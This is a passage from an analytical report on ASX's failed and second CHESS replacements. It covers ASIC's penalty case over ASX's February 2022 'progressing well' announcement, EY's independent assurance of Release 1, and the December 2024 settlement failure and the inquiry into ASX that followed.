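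Accenture rated Digital Asset's new plan as high risk, had little confidence in it, and made 45 recommendations. ASX published the review on 17 November 2022 and stopped the project the same day. ASX's own assessment had also found significant problems, and tests showed the failures under load, so the case against the project did not rest only on Accenture's opinion. This matters because ASX later hired Accenture to help build the next replacement, which might make a reader wary of its criticism of the first.

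### Why nobody found this sooner

On the day ASX published the review, ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, said it was "altogether unsatisfactory" that such problems had come to light so late in a critical project (Bragg, 2022, *ASIC and RBA urge ASX to address ‘serious deficiencies’*). They emerged late in large part because of how the two companies tested.

Digital Asset ran its system tests without a ledger, so they could hardly have revealed the latency and contention that arose on the way to the ledger and back. Only one environment, which ASX used for performance tests, combined the application, the ledger and the other components. ASX also had to repeat some of Digital Asset's tests after it received the code.

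The schedule made matters worse. ASX had promised its users fixed dates, and users mostly needed working functions to build their own connections. ASX told the Parliament of Australia that some of the key non-functional requirements had been "quite late in the project schedule", and that the serious problems emerged there. An early test of settlement at full load would have delayed some functions visible to users, but it might have saved users several years of work on a design that ASX then dropped.

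The two companies also disagreed about how many trades a day the new system was meant to handle. Digital Asset said that early estimates called for two million. It said the requirement rose to around 15 million after trading peaked at about 7.2 million in March 2020, and parts of the design that had been difficult to scale became "completely untenable". ASX replied that the two million figure had applied only to the proof of concept. It said the original target for go-live was ten million, and a path to further growth had always been a core requirement.

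The target rose more than sevenfold according to Digital Asset, and by half according to ASX. ASX's version makes its project management look better but raises doubts about its decision in 2017. If the proof of concept needed to handle only two million trades a day, it tested a fifth of the load ASX wanted at launch.

Digital Asset also blamed ASX for wanting a transformed system that preserved old processes. This criticism has support from Helen Bird and William Klein of Swinburne Law School, who told the Parliament of Australia that ASX had never decided whether it wanted a like-for-like replacement or something far more ambitious. They said ASX kept changing the requirements and so never finished the design stage, although it started building in 2020. ASX answered that it had first proposed a like-for-like replacement, that users had asked for more, and that it had fixed the scope in September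 2018 after two years of consultation. Digital Asset also argued that the netting requirement would not scale on any modern system, which is hard to accept in full because large clearing houses elsewhere depend on netting.

The project had several outside reviews. EY examined its governance in November 2019, its new timetable in September 2020 and its general health in May 2021. In November 2021 ASIC imposed licence conditions that required an independent expert, and ASX appointed EY after consulting the regulators. On 28 February 2022 EY concluded that ASX's assurance programme was fit for purpose, provided that ASX acted on three recommendations. This conclusion could be correct even though the application was failing, because EY had assessed whether ASX planned suitable checks, not whether the software could settle a day's trades.

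ASIC was holding detailed sessions with ASX on the project at least once a quarter. Even so, on 11 February 2022 ASIC told the committee that "the technology has actually been built" and that the next 14 months would be spent on testing. This was far more optimistic than the private draft plan of the supplier, Digital Asset, which had put a complete application nine months away. ASIC's evidence to the committee does not show whether it had seen that plan.

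### What the failure cost

ASX had recorded its spending on the new software as an asset because it expected the software to bring in future income. Once it doubted that it would use the software, it had to write the asset off. ASX (2022) estimated the charge at A$245–255 million before tax, or A$172–179 million after tax, and assured shareholders that the charge would not affect dividends. The old CHESS kept working throughout.

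Users had also spent money, but nobody has a reliable total. In an answer to the committee, ASIC reported costs of at least A$62 million from ten users and estimated A$62–100 million for all users. Those figures probably include upgrades that some firms would have wanted anyway, and exclude management time and missed opportunities. The stockbrokers' association counted A$69 million from the third of its members that replied. The share registry company Computershare had more than 60 people working on the project for over five years and spent A$15–20 million. These estimates overlap, so they cannot be added together.

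The project was meant to make the market safer, but it delayed another safeguard. According to ASIC, firms had reserved staff for four successive dates and so put off other work, including preparations ASIC had requested for moving their trading to another exchange if ASX's market failed.

In February 2023 ASX set up a fund of up to A$70 million for key participants to recognise the longer timeline. ASX pays the money to firms that contribute to the new project, so the fund is only partly compensation for the old one.

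### Seven weeks at red

ASIC sued ASX over announcements ASX made on 10 February 2022, not over the quality of the system. At the time, the project was still running and due to go live in April 2023.

ASX tracked the project with red, amber and green ratings, which managers use to summarise progress for people who cannot follow every detail. Its definition of red included significant problems for which effective solutions were not in place, and concern about "a material threat to project outcomes". The rating passed up through the company as follows, according to the facts that both sides agreed for the court:

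| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 December 2021 (approximately) | Digital Asset proposes its draft plan, with completion in November 2022 |
| 21 December | The steering group rates the whole project and the application red |
| 31 January 2022 | The project governance group hears that no solution to the delivery dates is currently available |
| 3 February | The board's audit and risk committee hears that the project is red |
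| 9 February | ASX's boards discuss the rating and the next day's announcements |
| 10 February | ASX tells the market that the project is "progressing well" |
| 28 March | ASX announces a strong likelihood of delay |

Digital Asset had rated its own delivery red much earlier, between June and November 2021, according to the chronology in ASIC (2024). The warning was therefore passed upwards, though slowly.

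According to the minutes of 9 February, the directors noted the red rating and the comments about the project in ASX's forthcoming results, and asked management where the project stood. Management replied that Digital Asset's chief executive had "verbally committed" to deliver the software for the second test environment between mid-March and early April. On that basis, management considered the project to be on its critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay moves the final date, and told the boards that "on track" was accurate. The directors then asked how the missing functions would affect users.

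They had asked about the mismatch between the rating and the announcement, but accepted a spoken promise from a supplier that was already late. The rating was still red, and the software would have been incomplete even if the supplier had kept its promise.

The wording of the announcement also changed that day. A draft described the project as "progressing well" and the functional build for customers as "largely complete". Tim Hogben, the executive in charge, deleted the claim about the build but kept "progressing well". After the board meeting, ASX added "progressing well, with the fully integrized industry test environment open and operating successfully" to a notice that its chief executive, Dominic Stevens, was retiring. Stevens replied that it "looks good". ASX released the notice shortly after 9.19 the next morning, when the public did not know about the red rating.

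### The test that the court applied

Australian law prohibits misleading conduct in relation to financial services and separately prohibits false or misleading claims about the quality or performance of services. The court first identifies what the company said and checks that it said it in trade or commerce. It then decides what an ordinary, reasonable member of the audience would understand the words to mean, and whether that meaning was false or likely to mislead. The regulator does not have to show that anyone was deceived or that the company meant to deceive, and ASIC accepted that ASX had not meant to.

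ASX's audience included investors, CHESS users and companies writing software for the new system. "Progressing well" was an opinion, so the case depended on whether ASX had reasonable grounds for it. Justice Markovic relied on the red rating, the project's departure from its critical path in December and the reduced scope of the test environments. Even if Digital Asset's promise had put the project back on its critical path by 10 February, ASX would still have lacked reasonable grounds, because it was pushing unfinished work into the time left before go-live. An operator therefore cannot safely report progress by listing the milestones it has reached if it reached some of them by removing work they were meant to include.

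ASIC sued ASX in August 2024, and ASX filed its defence that November, as Mondo Visione's *ASX Files Its Defence In The ASIC Proceedings* (2024) reported. ASX conceded only when it settled on 15 June 2026, the day a three-week trial was due to start.

In return, ASIC dropped two other allegations (ASX, 2026). ASIC's *Originating process* (2024) had alleged that ASX also misled the market by implying that the project was "tracking to the project's Published Plan" and was on track to go live in April 2023. The court therefore never decided whether "on track for Go-Live April 2023", which ASX had published on the same morning, was misleading. ASX might have defended that statement by pointing to the supplier's promise, and a trial would have tested how far such a promise could support it.

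The settlement also left largely untested whether a remark about building a system concerns the quality of a service. The question matters because only the provision on the quality of services carries a fine. In preparing for trial, ASX had argued that such a remark does not concern quality. Justice Markovic acknowledged the argument but accepted the two sides' joint position that progress on the system was one of its qualities, so another company could still contest the point.

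### How A$20.5 million compares

The maximum fine for each breach was the greatest of three amounts:

- A fixed sum of A$11.1 million.
- Three times the benefit from the breach, which neither side could calculate.
- A tenth of annual turnover, up to A$555 million. ASX's turnover was about A$1.01 billion, so this came to A$101 million.

The limit was therefore A$101 million per breach, but ASX committed a breach each time someone opened the notice on its website or received a copy. Nobody knew how often that had happened, and the theoretical maximum penalty was too large to be meaningful.

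ASIC and ASX jointly proposed a penalty of A$20.5 million. When the parties agree on a penalty, an Australian court decides whether the sum is appropriate, and does not replace it merely because it might have chosen another. Justice Markovic looked mainly at deterrence. ASX runs critical infrastructure and publishes the governance principles for other listed companies, and its chair, chief executive and responsible executive had all been directly involved in approving the announcements. For almost seven weeks, until ASX warned of the delay, users risked spending money based on what ASX had said. In ASX's favour, the breaches all came from one statement, and it had not misled anyone deliberately. It also had no previous finding of this kind against it, and had cooperated with the investigation, apologised and spared the court a trial.

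The penalty was based on judgement rather than a formula, as was the Bank of England's £20 million starting point for Vocalink. It equals about 8% of the write-off, 4% of ASX's net profit for the 2022 financial year and a fifth of the maximum for a single breach. ASX also paid A$3 million towards ASIC's costs. The court made the order almost four and a half years after the statement. By then, other people held all three leadership posts, and none of the three former leaders was a defendant in the case.

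ASX wrote off A$250 million on software that it could not use, and paid the A$20.5 million fine for describing the project wrongly on one day. If it had built the same system but announced in February 2022 that the project's status was red, it would have had the same write-off but would not have faced a case of this kind. The fine also did not cover everything that users had spent since 2016, because the statement could have influenced their spending only after 10 February 2022.

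ASIC had few ways to penalise the failure itself. ASX's licences required it to provide clearing and settlement, which it was still doing with the old CHESS. ASIC told the Parliament of Australia that its powers over ASX were limited to measures such as imposing licence conditions and cancelling the licence, which would have had serious effects across the economy. In October 2020 the regulators had announced that they expected ASX to replace CHESS as soon as it safely could, but this was not a binding order like the one that Vocalink broke. A binding date might have led ASX to switch on a system that could not settle the market's trades.

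In 2020 the regulators insisted that ASX give them independent assurance before it moved the market to the new system. ASX stopped the project before that move, after Accenture's review. The old system was still running, so the failure did not interrupt settlement, though it cost a great deal of money.

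## Australia's second CHESS replacement: checks required by licence

In 2021, ASIC required ASX to have an outside expert check its work on replacing CHESS, because a separate upgrade had shut the share market in November 2020. The requirement was still in force when ASX abandoned its first replacement in November 2022, and it carried over to the second attempt, the first part of which went into use in April 2026.

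### An upgrade that passed its readiness checks

Over the weekend of 14 and 15 November 2020, ASX installed a new version of its trading platform, which runs on Nasdaq software, according to Markets Media's *Review of ASX November 2020 Market Outage Completes*. The new version had a defect in how it handled tailor-made combinations, which are unusual orders that trade several securities together or not at all.

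According to ASX (2020), the fault occurred when a trader updated a quote for a combination while the order book already held orders for both that combination and one of the securities in it. The software then generated an order it should not have, with the wrong identification number. Market data for some securities went missing, arrived late or appeared twice.

Brokers noticed before ASX did, because ASX had no automatic check for errors in its own market data. They saw buying prices above selling prices, which should not happen during normal trading. ASX closed the market at 10.24 a.m., 24 minutes after it opened, and reopened it the next day with combinations disabled. In its review of the outage, ASIC (2021) put the day's trading at A$567 million, compared with a daily average of A$10 billion the week before. Chi-X, the rival exchange now called Cboe, stayed open, but only A$14 million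 of the day's trading took place after ASX closed.

ASX had tested the upgrade but had not replayed real orders from past trading days or asked brokers to simulate a normal day's business. ASIC thought either test might have produced the sequence that exposed the defect. Hong Kong's derivatives exchange had a similar failure involving the same type of message, and tested its repair in a practice session with its members.

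The regulators told ASX that they expected an independent review, and ASX appointed IBM. ASIC's *Update on the independent expert review of November’s ASX Trade outage* (2021) summarised the results. IBM found that ASX had met or exceeded leading industry practice in 58 of the 75 capabilities it assessed, but had fallen short in managing risks, specifying requirements, planning tests and following its own procedures. The count gives a good business case the same weight as a good test plan, so it doesn't show how serious the shortfalls were.

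ASX had also completed its formal readiness process, and several parties had verified it without objecting to the launch. IBM nevertheless identified seven signs that the platform was not ready:

- the software's past quality record
- further testing that people had noted was needed
- the number of open defects
- gaps in end-to-end testing
- the approach of the year-end period when brokers freeze changes to their systems
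- the project's own ratings of how likely its risks were
- no evidence that anyone had challenged those ratings or the decision to launch.

Much of this information was available before the launch. The readiness process confirmed that people had completed the required steps, but nobody used the warning signs to argue for a delay.

### Conditions on three licences

ASIC responded in November 2021 by adding conditions to three of the ASX group's licences. Under the conditions on the exchange's licence, ASX had to fix the problems behind the outage, and its board had to attest that the company had adequate controls, skills and resources (ASIC 2021). The board also had to name the executives responsible, with consequences for their pay.

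The clearing and settlement companies' licence conditions concerned the CHESS replacement. ASX had to appoint an expert, with ASIC's approval, to assess whether ASX's assurance plan was fit for purpose, identify any shortfalls and report regularly to ASIC. ASX appointed EY that December.

ASX did not oppose the conditions, and ASIC ended its investigation of the outage once it had imposed them. ASX (2021) announced that ASIC had found no breach of ASX's licence conditions. ASX therefore paid no penalty for the outage, but it accepted several years of outside checks.

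EY concluded in ASX's *Final Independent Expert Quarterly Report* that ASX had closed all 59 of IBM's recommendations. The conditions on the CHESS project outlasted the first design. In a letter about the project's delay, ASIC and RBA (2022) reminded ASX's board that the conditions remained in force.

### Why ASX split the new system in two

In November 2023 ASX chose to base its second replacement on an existing product from a global technology supplier. It also dropped the plan to move the whole market in a single cutover. Release 1 would replace clearing, and Release 2, in 2029, would replace settlement, corporate actions and the register of shareholdings.

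ASX expected the split to reduce overall risk and make the change easier for users. Release 1 mainly affected the exchanges that send trades to CHESS, so only a few organisations had to connect to the new system on the first day. Release 2 will also affect brokers, share registries and payment providers. Meanwhile, the old CHESS continues to settle trades.

Clearing is also easier to reverse. ASX agreed a plan with the exchanges for returning to the old system on the first Monday if necessary. A settlement that fails partway is much harder to undo. The day after the 2020 outage, in an unrelated incident, the old CHESS froze after buyers' payments had gone through but before their shares had moved. ASX completed the settlement that evening, almost five hours late. If ASX had failed to do so, it could have held the shares until the next day or tried to reverse the payments. The RBA thought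 a reversal was unlikely to be feasible because payment providers would have had to cooperate voluntarily.

Splitting the project has caused problems, however. ASX gave priority to Release 1, so it began testing the second batch of Release 2 functions late, in mid-April 2026, which put at risk its plan to open them to software providers in June. Users also told EY they were concerned about the long timetable for Release 2 and its effect on their staff and costs.

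### Who checked whom

The checks on Release 1 had four layers, each relying partly on the one before:

| Layer | Its task |
|---|---|
| Project team | Build the system and test it |
| Reviewers | Examine particular parts of the team's work, such as security or data migration |
| EY, as independent expert | Judge whether the reviews covered the right risks, in enough depth and in time |
| ASIC and the RBA | Read EY's reports and supervise ASX |

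According to EY's *Independent assessment of the CHESS Project Assurance Plan* (2025), the reviewers followed ASX's assurance plan, which ASX first approved in June 2024. An ASX forum met monthly to approve the scope, timing and reviewer for each piece of work. ASX therefore decided what the reviewers would examine, and EY assessed whether those decisions were sound.

Under EY's definition, the plan was "fit for purpose" if it covered the project's material risks and if the kind, depth, timing and order of the reviews suited the project's size and complexity. The plan could meet this definition even if the new system did not work.

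### From 35 planned reviews to 38

In June 2025 ASX approved a revised plan with 35 activities for Release 1. They covered these areas:

| Area | What the reviewers examined |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test plans, whether the tests covered every requirement, and the results |
| Data migration | Trial transfers of records from the old system to the new one |
| Security | Security requirements, and simulated attacks on the test and live systems |
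| Cloud | The design and operation of the cloud services that host the system |
| Capacity | Results of tests of speed, volume and recovery |
| Users | ASX's support for the exchanges as they tested and rehearsed |
| Cutover | The switch to the new system and the support available afterwards |
| Operations | Daily procedures, staffing and incident playbooks (instructions for handling failures) |

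Some subjects had two or three reviews at different stages. Reviewers might first assess whether a control was well designed, and later whether it worked in practice.

The data migration reviews are the clearest example of EY improving a check. A reviewer was supposed to establish independently whether the controls on the transfer of records worked. The reviewer read the project team's reconciliation reports, which compared the records in the two systems, but did not check that the reports were complete and accurate.

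Suppose the old system holds 100,000 records and 200 of them fail to transfer. If the program that writes the report leaves out the same 200 records, the report will show a perfect match, and a reviewer who reads only the report will approve a faulty transfer.

In its December 2025 report to ASX (2025), EY found that the review had only partly met its objective, and recommended independent tests of the controls. ASX added a review to carry out these tests, and EY later accepted that this closed the gap. Two more new reviews covered cloud services and simulated attacks, which earlier reviews had missed. The three additions brought the total to 38 reviews.

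In late 2025 ASX also took Release 1 out of the next periodic "health check", which EY had expected to examine how the project managed its risks. ASX considered this a low-risk change and made it partly to relieve pressure on the project team. EY concluded that nobody had examined the project's risk management as a whole.

That gap mattered because the project could lower a risk's rating once it had decided how to respond, and again after responding. For instance, a team worried about slow processing could lower that risk's rating by planning a speed test, before running it. EY warned that the ratings might not reflect the project's current exposure, and committed to examining how the project closed and accepted risks in a report EY would write before go-live.

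The project had fallen behind on its internal tests, so ASX had postponed eight reviews by one to four months. In December, EY told ASX that 12 reviews remained, with little or no time to spare, and that any problems from the reviews might be too late to fix before launch. ASX kept its April launch date and completed the reviews. EY later judged that the delays had not affected the go-live decision.

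### Closing findings and checking independence

ASX logged each reviewer's findings and tracked the repairs. Where an outside reviewer's contract covered follow-up, the reviewer had to judge whether the proposed fix would solve the problem and then check the evidence that ASX had made the repair. EY inspected the records of 17 findings that ASX had closed between June 2024 and March 2026 and found no material exceptions.

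A count of findings can understate the problems reviewers saw. EY recorded two problems as "observations" rather than findings because the project was already working on them. It did not think they threatened the launch, but such problems can still cause trouble until they are fixed.

EY's June 2026 report to ASX shows who carried out the 38 reviews. One outside firm did 20, other outside firms did nine and EY did three. Two teams within ASX, independent of the project but not of the company, did the other six. The internal auditors did four and the delivery assurance team did two.

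ASX checked the main firm's independence by asking whether the firm had taken on new work that might create a conflict of interest. The firm's own account leaders reviewed its engagements. The other outside firms confirmed their independence and accepted contract terms on conflicts. EY considered this process appropriate, though the process relied heavily on firms' statements about themselves.

EY's role was not entirely separate either, because the plan it had to assess included its own three reviews. It was therefore partly judging its own work when it declared the plan's coverage sufficient.

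### Two reports before go-live

EY had to give two formal opinions before the launch:

| | Pre Go-Live Report | Pre Go-Live Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the requirement | The licence conditions | A letter from ASIC in November 2021 |
| Deadline | At least 14 days before go-live | One week before the go-live decision |
| Main questions | Has ASX carried out the repairs that earlier experts recommended, and must it do any remaining work before launch? | Has the assurance plan met its objectives? Is the governance of testing adequate? Is the process for the go-live decision well designed, and has ASX followed it? |

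EY's second opinion was due before the cutover weekend, but the decision process included checkpoints during that weekend. EY could say whether those checkpoints were well designed, but not whether ASX had followed them.

The plan was meant to help deliver a working system and to promote confidence among ASX's staff and users. The second objective was also an odd thing to ask an expert to confirm, because good checks may well increase confidence but should reduce it when the system has serious problems.

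EY completed the Pre Go-Live Report on 30 March 2026, three weeks before the launch. It made no findings and recommended no further repairs. On 2 April ASX told its technical committee that it had addressed all the review findings relevant to go-live. Capital Brief's *ASX releases first CHESS upgrade* reported that three assurance and delivery risks were still outstanding earlier that month and could have caused a delay. Both can be true, since a project may face risks that no reviewer has recorded as a finding.

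The final decision took several steps. According to ASX's *CHESS Release 1 Go-Live preparation* (2026), a forum on the afternoon of Friday 17 April was to confirm that every exchange had met the acceptance criteria. A meeting an hour later would decide whether to start the cutover. ASX's *CHESS Release 1 Cutover* (2026) scheduled a last confirmation for about 9.30 on Monday morning, after the weekend's work and half an hour before trading began.

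By then ASX had evidence it had lacked in 2020. It had held two rehearsals with the exchanges, in November and February. It had also run the old and new systems side by side to compare their results, and the first round of these parallel runs processed more than 34 million trades. The four market operators that EY interviewed praised the reviews. They also said the rehearsals and parallel runs, which had shown them the system at work, had made them confident about the launch. These exercises addressed much the same weakness ASIC had found after the trading outage.

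### The first weeks of Release 1

Release 1 went live on Monday 20 April 2026. It processed more than 3.5 million trades that day and over 18.5 million in the first week, without downtime. The old CHESS settled the day's batch as usual. ASIC's *Market Integrity Update* (2026) called the launch successful and noted that the market had completed its first full cycle from trade to settlement.

On 29 April, one market operator had a connection problem at about 4 pm. ASX restored the service, processed all the trade messages and took steps to prevent a repeat. It also recorded a few minor incidents that did not affect business. ASX expected Release 1 to cost no more than its estimate of about A$125 million, according to its launch announcement on Mondo Visione (2026).

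This was a far better start than the trading platform had in 2020, but the first day's volume was only about half the peak of March 2020. The evidence that the system can handle a crisis comes mainly from testing, including a performance test with 21 million trades. Settlement, which the first replacement could not do at full scale, has not yet been introduced.

### How much EY's approval proves

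The successful launch does not show that EY's checks were necessary, because good engineering, the smaller release and the rehearsals might have been enough. But EY did cause ASX to test the data migration more thoroughly. While ASX could still act, EY also reported that time was short and that risk ratings were being lowered early.

EY's approval was still limited evidence, as its similar conclusion about the first replacement had shown. Its approval of the second plan was stronger evidence, partly because reviewers had by then examined capacity test results and whether controls worked in practice.

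EY's June 2026 report to ASX set out further limits on its work, which was much narrower than the term "independent expert" might suggest. EY did not follow auditing or assurance standards, and its report "does not express any form of assurance". It did not set out to find defects in ASX's computer systems, and it relied on public material and documents that ASX supplied at its request. The licence conditions required EY to "oversee" the repairs that followed the trading outage, but EY interpreted this as testing whether ASX had considered those repairs in its assurance plan.

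ASX was also the client and paid for the work. EY said in its terms that it had "considered only the interests of the Client", although ASIC and the RBA could rely on its reports. In its other work at ASX, EY had audited two special reports that ASIC demanded in 2023, and it continued to assess ASX's maintenance of the old CHESS.

A consultant with this much work from one company has a reason to avoid upsetting it. ASIC's power to approve the expert is a partial safeguard, since an expert who is too lenient might lose the regulator's trust. Accenture's review of the first replacement was severely critical even though the operator paid for it, but Accenture had examined the software itself.

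Outsiders also have less to go on because ASX redacted EY's June 2026 report before publishing it. The public version hides who was accountable for the assurance plan, although ASIC had wanted named executives to answer for ASX's technology. It also hides which body approved the plan and the names of many documents EY inspected. Some secrecy is reasonable, particularly about security. EY's *Independent Assessment of CHESS Roadmap Program and CHESS Roadmap Update* (2026), which covers the old system, omits details of security and some continuity work because they are commercially sensitive. The redactions matter less to ASIC and the RBA, which EY's reports are meant to inform, but they make it harder for users to judge the evidence.

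Another layer of review may also give regulators a reason to look less closely themselves. The parliamentary committee that investigated the first replacement counted more than 20 substantial interventions by ASIC and the RBA in three years. It doubted that more interventions and consultants' reviews would help, and said the regulators needed to act earlier, choose their targets better and understand the technology. The later inquiry into ASX also found that the company had too many reviews.

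### If EY had objected

EY could not have stopped the launch on its own. The licence conditions required it to report, and ASX made the go-live decision. But an objection from EY would still have put ASX under strong pressure, because the regulators had a standing demand for independent assurance.

If ASX had wanted to proceed anyway, the regulators could have tried several formal measures:

- **A direction to wait.** The law allowed a regulator, in certain circumstances, to order a clearing house to reduce risk to the financial system. Reforms that strengthened the regulators' powers took effect in September 2024. The original proposals would have moved this power from ASIC to the RBA and let the RBA give directions to protect financial stability.
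- **A new licence condition.** ASIC could have sought to prohibit the launch until ASX had dealt with EY's objection.
- **A second opinion.** ASIC can require ASX to appoint an expert, whom ASIC must approve, to report on specified matters. It used this power for CHESS in March 2025, in ASIC's *Notices issued pursuant to s823BB(4) of the Corporations Act 2001* (2025).
- **Cancelling the licence.** Australian law permits competing clearing houses, but ASIC (2025) describes ASX as the only provider for the share market, so this was no more practical than it had been during the first replacement.

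A direction would have suited a last-minute dispute best. EY's report could arrive as little as 14 days before launch, but a thorough second opinion might take months, and Accenture had needed 12 weeks. A direction would also have been much easier to defend than closing ASX, because the old CHESS was still running and could have kept clearing trades while ASX fixed the problem.

The 14 days will be much less useful for Release 2, because brokers, registries and payment providers will all have prepared for the same date and any delay will cost them money. EY can reduce that cost by raising serious doubts in its six-monthly reports, well before the final deadline.

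## The 2024 settlement failure and the inquiry into ASX

ASX and its regulators could delay a doubtful replacement for CHESS because the old system was still working. The old system failed on Friday 20 December 2024, so ASX could not settle the day's share trades and, for the first time, moved them all to Monday. In response, the RBA gave ASX a rating it had never given to any operator, and in June 2025 ASIC opened an inquiry into the whole company.

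### From the alert to the repair

The batch that settles the day's trades normally starts at 11.30 a.m. The timeline below combines ASX's *CHESS Batch Settlement Incident Review* (2025), the RBA's *Out-of-cycle assessment of ASX Clear Pty Ltd and ASX Settlement Pty Ltd* (2025) and a case study by Whitfield, Holman and Debelle (2026) in the *Inquiry into ASX Group Final Report*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
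| **Friday** 11.32 a.m. | An alert shows that the batch has stopped at the step that authorises payments |
| 12.05 p.m. | ASX tells users about the delay, and tells the regulators 12 minutes later |
| 12.07 p.m. | ASX rates the incident 3 on a scale from 1 (most severe) to 5 |
| 12.49 p.m. | ASX raises the rating to 2 after senior executives review it |
| 12.55 p.m. | Members of the crisis team join a call and decide not to convene the team |
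| 5.05 p.m. | ASX starts preparing to postpone settlement |
| 5.55 p.m. | ASX announces the postponement |
| 6.31 p.m. | Engineers identify a possible workaround |
| 7.30 p.m. | ASX cancels the day's settlement instructions and reschedules them |
| **Saturday** morning | Work on the cause stops for four hours while the engineers take a break |
| About 3.30 p.m. | ASX looks for more outside help |
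| 4.30 p.m. | The crisis team convenes |
| **Sunday** about 4.30 a.m. | An outside specialist becomes available |
| 10.30 a.m. | The engineers and the specialist find the cause |
| 4.10 p.m. | ASX installs corrected software |
| **Monday** 12.30 to 1.08 p.m. | CHESS settles two days' trades in one batch |

ASX first rated the halt of the national settlement system in the middle of the severity scale. It raised the rating 42 minutes later, but took more than a day to reverse its decision about the crisis team. ASX left the ratings out of its public chronology, where it credited its own engineers with the fix and did not mention the specialist.

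ASX had only one core engineering team working on the problem and nobody to relieve it. It sought help from a specialist at an overseas supplier who had helped to build CHESS in the 1990s, but its usual support arrangements did not cover this. ASX took 28 hours to ask for the help, the specialist became available 13 hours later, and finding the cause took about six more hours. If ASX had asked immediately and the later steps had taken just as long, it would have found the cause at about 6.30 on Saturday morning, still too late for Friday's settlement.

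A tested fallback would have given ASX a better chance of meeting the international aims of two-hour recovery and same-day settlement, which are part of the RBA's standards. The batch has seven steps, and the RBA found that ASX had a recognised fallback for only one, submitting payments to the RBA's settlement system. The RBA had designed that fallback itself. CHESS could also reschedule transactions, but ASX and its members had not tested a plan for rescheduling a whole batch.

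ASX had the payment deadline extended twice, from 4.30 to 6 p.m., while its engineers tried to fix the problem. Firms it consulted that afternoon preferred a late settlement to a postponed one, though some users later complained that the decision had taken too long. ASX has since introduced a decision point at 3.30 p.m. This gives users certainty earlier, but ASX may sometimes abandon a repair that would have worked.

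The weekend limited the damage, because ASX needed almost 53 hours to install the repair. At the same pace, a failure on a Tuesday would also have stopped Wednesday's settlement. The repair would have arrived 20 minutes before Thursday's normal payment deadline, which is less than the 38 minutes that Monday's batch took. The workaround might have helped sooner, since early tests on Saturday suggested it was viable.

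Trading and clearing continued throughout, and ASX found no corrupted data. However, ASX kept margin that it would normally have returned on Friday, and on Monday it called for margin on three days of unsettled trades instead of two. Some firms came under pressure for cash. ASX waived its penalty fees for failed settlements until the end of the month and set aside A$1 million for rebates.

### An error from 2014

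CHESS reserves "pages" of memory for the records of everyone who takes part in a settlement batch. It calculates how many pages it needs by counting the authorised users and adding a buffer. In 2014 ASX launched mFund, a service for buying unlisted managed funds through a broker. Each fund with transactions to settle also needs a record, but ASX did not add the funds to the calculation.

The mistake went unnoticed for ten years because the last page had spare room. A week before the failure, a settlement member resigned. The invented figures below show how losing one user could stop the batch, assuming a page holds 100 records and 30 funds have transactions to settle.

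| | Before the resignation | After the resignation |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised users | 395 | 394 |
| Users plus a buffer of 6 | 401 | 400 |
| Pages reserved | 5 | 4 |
| Records that fit | 500 | 400 |
| Records needed, including funds | 425 | 424 |

ASX had tested CHESS's capacity since 2023 and said the system had previously run with significantly more users. A capacity test normally adds load, so it could easily miss an error that appears when the number of users falls. Someone could have found this error only by reading the calculation and knowing how mFund worked, or by testing the system with user numbers close to the edge of a page.

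### The risk of keeping an old system

ASX made the error while adding a product to a system that was then about 20 years old. The system's age did not cause the error, but it slowed the repair because few people still understood the software. A long record of reliable service is weak evidence that an operator can repair a system quickly.

ASX has other systems in this position. Austraclear, which settles more than A$80 billion of bond and other debt transactions a day, has been very reliable, but it dates from 2006 and a small group of developers maintains its code. In November 2022 an internal assessment of 46 critical systems and infrastructure found that almost 40% of them were outside the board's risk limits. Internal auditors later named lack of funding and priority as a main cause of the company's problems with outdated technology.

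After years of postponing upgrades, ASX now has to replace several systems at once. Whitfield and colleagues warned that these projects could depend on one another in ways nobody had noticed. The RBA found in 2025 that the same key people were supporting the CHESS replacement, the old systems and wider improvement programmes. The first release of the new CHESS has not removed the risk of another failure like the one in December 2024, because the old system still handles settlement.

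A supervisor who delays a risky change therefore needs to know who could repair the existing system, and how fast. Supervisors also need to know this about new software written largely by AI. If an operator's staff approve code they don't fully understand, the operator could face a shortage of expertise within a few years of launch, whereas CHESS took decades to reach that point.

### The first response: a downgrade and another review

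ASX had promised the RBA in December 2022 that it would keep the resources and skills to run the old CHESS reliably until its replacement was ready. In March 2025 the RBA lowered its operational risk rating for ASX's share clearing and settlement companies from "partly observed" to "not observed". The RBA had never before issued that rating or revised a rating outside its annual cycle.

The RBA gave ASX until 30 April to explain how it would strengthen its staffing and outside support, and how it would complete settlement the same day if any of the seven steps failed. Despite the unprecedented rating, ASX's first response "fell well short of RBA expectations", according to the RBA, which questioned whether ASX's executives were acting on challenges from its boards.

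iTnews' *ASIC probes latest ASX CHESS glitch* reported that ASIC had opened an investigation into the failure. The heads of ASIC and the RBA also wrote jointly to ASX, warning that the regulators might use the powers they had gained in 2024. The regulators again responded to a failure by asking for a review, this one a new expert report on ASX's core technology. InvestorDaily's *RBA and ASIC push for immediate fixes after ASX's CHESS system incident* reported that ASIC expected ASX to publish a version of the report.

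### What the inquiry examined

The inquiry that ASIC announced on 16 June 2025 had a wider purpose. Sections 794C and 823C of the Corporations Act allow ASIC to assess how well licensed markets and clearing and settlement companies meet their obligations. For the first time, ASIC asked outsiders to contribute to such an assessment. The three were Rob Whitfield, a former bank executive, Christine Holman, a company director, and Guy Debelle, a former deputy governor of the RBA. Staff from ASIC, the RBA and two other regulators supported them.

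The panel conducted more than 140 interviews, considered more than 10,000 documents, held focus groups with ASX employees and hired seven experts. Whitfield, Holman and Debelle (2025), in *Inquiry into ASX Group Interim Report*, set out five findings:

- ASX had compromised the resilience of its systems to deliver high returns to shareholders.
- Its governance did not give enough attention to critical infrastructure, especially clearing and settlement.
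- It lacked the ambition to act as a steward of that infrastructure.
- Weak capabilities and a defensive culture were holding back change.
- The regulators' approach had not produced the results that anyone wanted.

The final report added that ASX's risk management and compliance were immature. For example, ASX had recorded more than 1,300 obligations in its main risk system, but had linked no controls to about 60% of them.

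The first finding rests partly on a comparison with exchange groups in other countries. ASX's operating costs were 23–38% of its revenue, while its peers averaged 40–46%. ASX also paid out 95% of its statutory profit as dividends over five years. Whitfield and colleagues accepted that differences in size and services made the comparison inconclusive by itself, and that ASX had not necessarily had more outages than its peers. Low spending could plausibly explain the shortage of engineers in December 2024, but it explains the 2014 mistake less well, because a better-funded company could also have made it.

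The panel made the fifth finding even though its terms of reference did not ask it to examine the regulators. The criticism is more credible because it was aimed at the body that had appointed the panel. But the panel was not fully independent of the people it was criticising, because one of its members was a former RBA official and regulators' staff supported it.

### More than 120 reports

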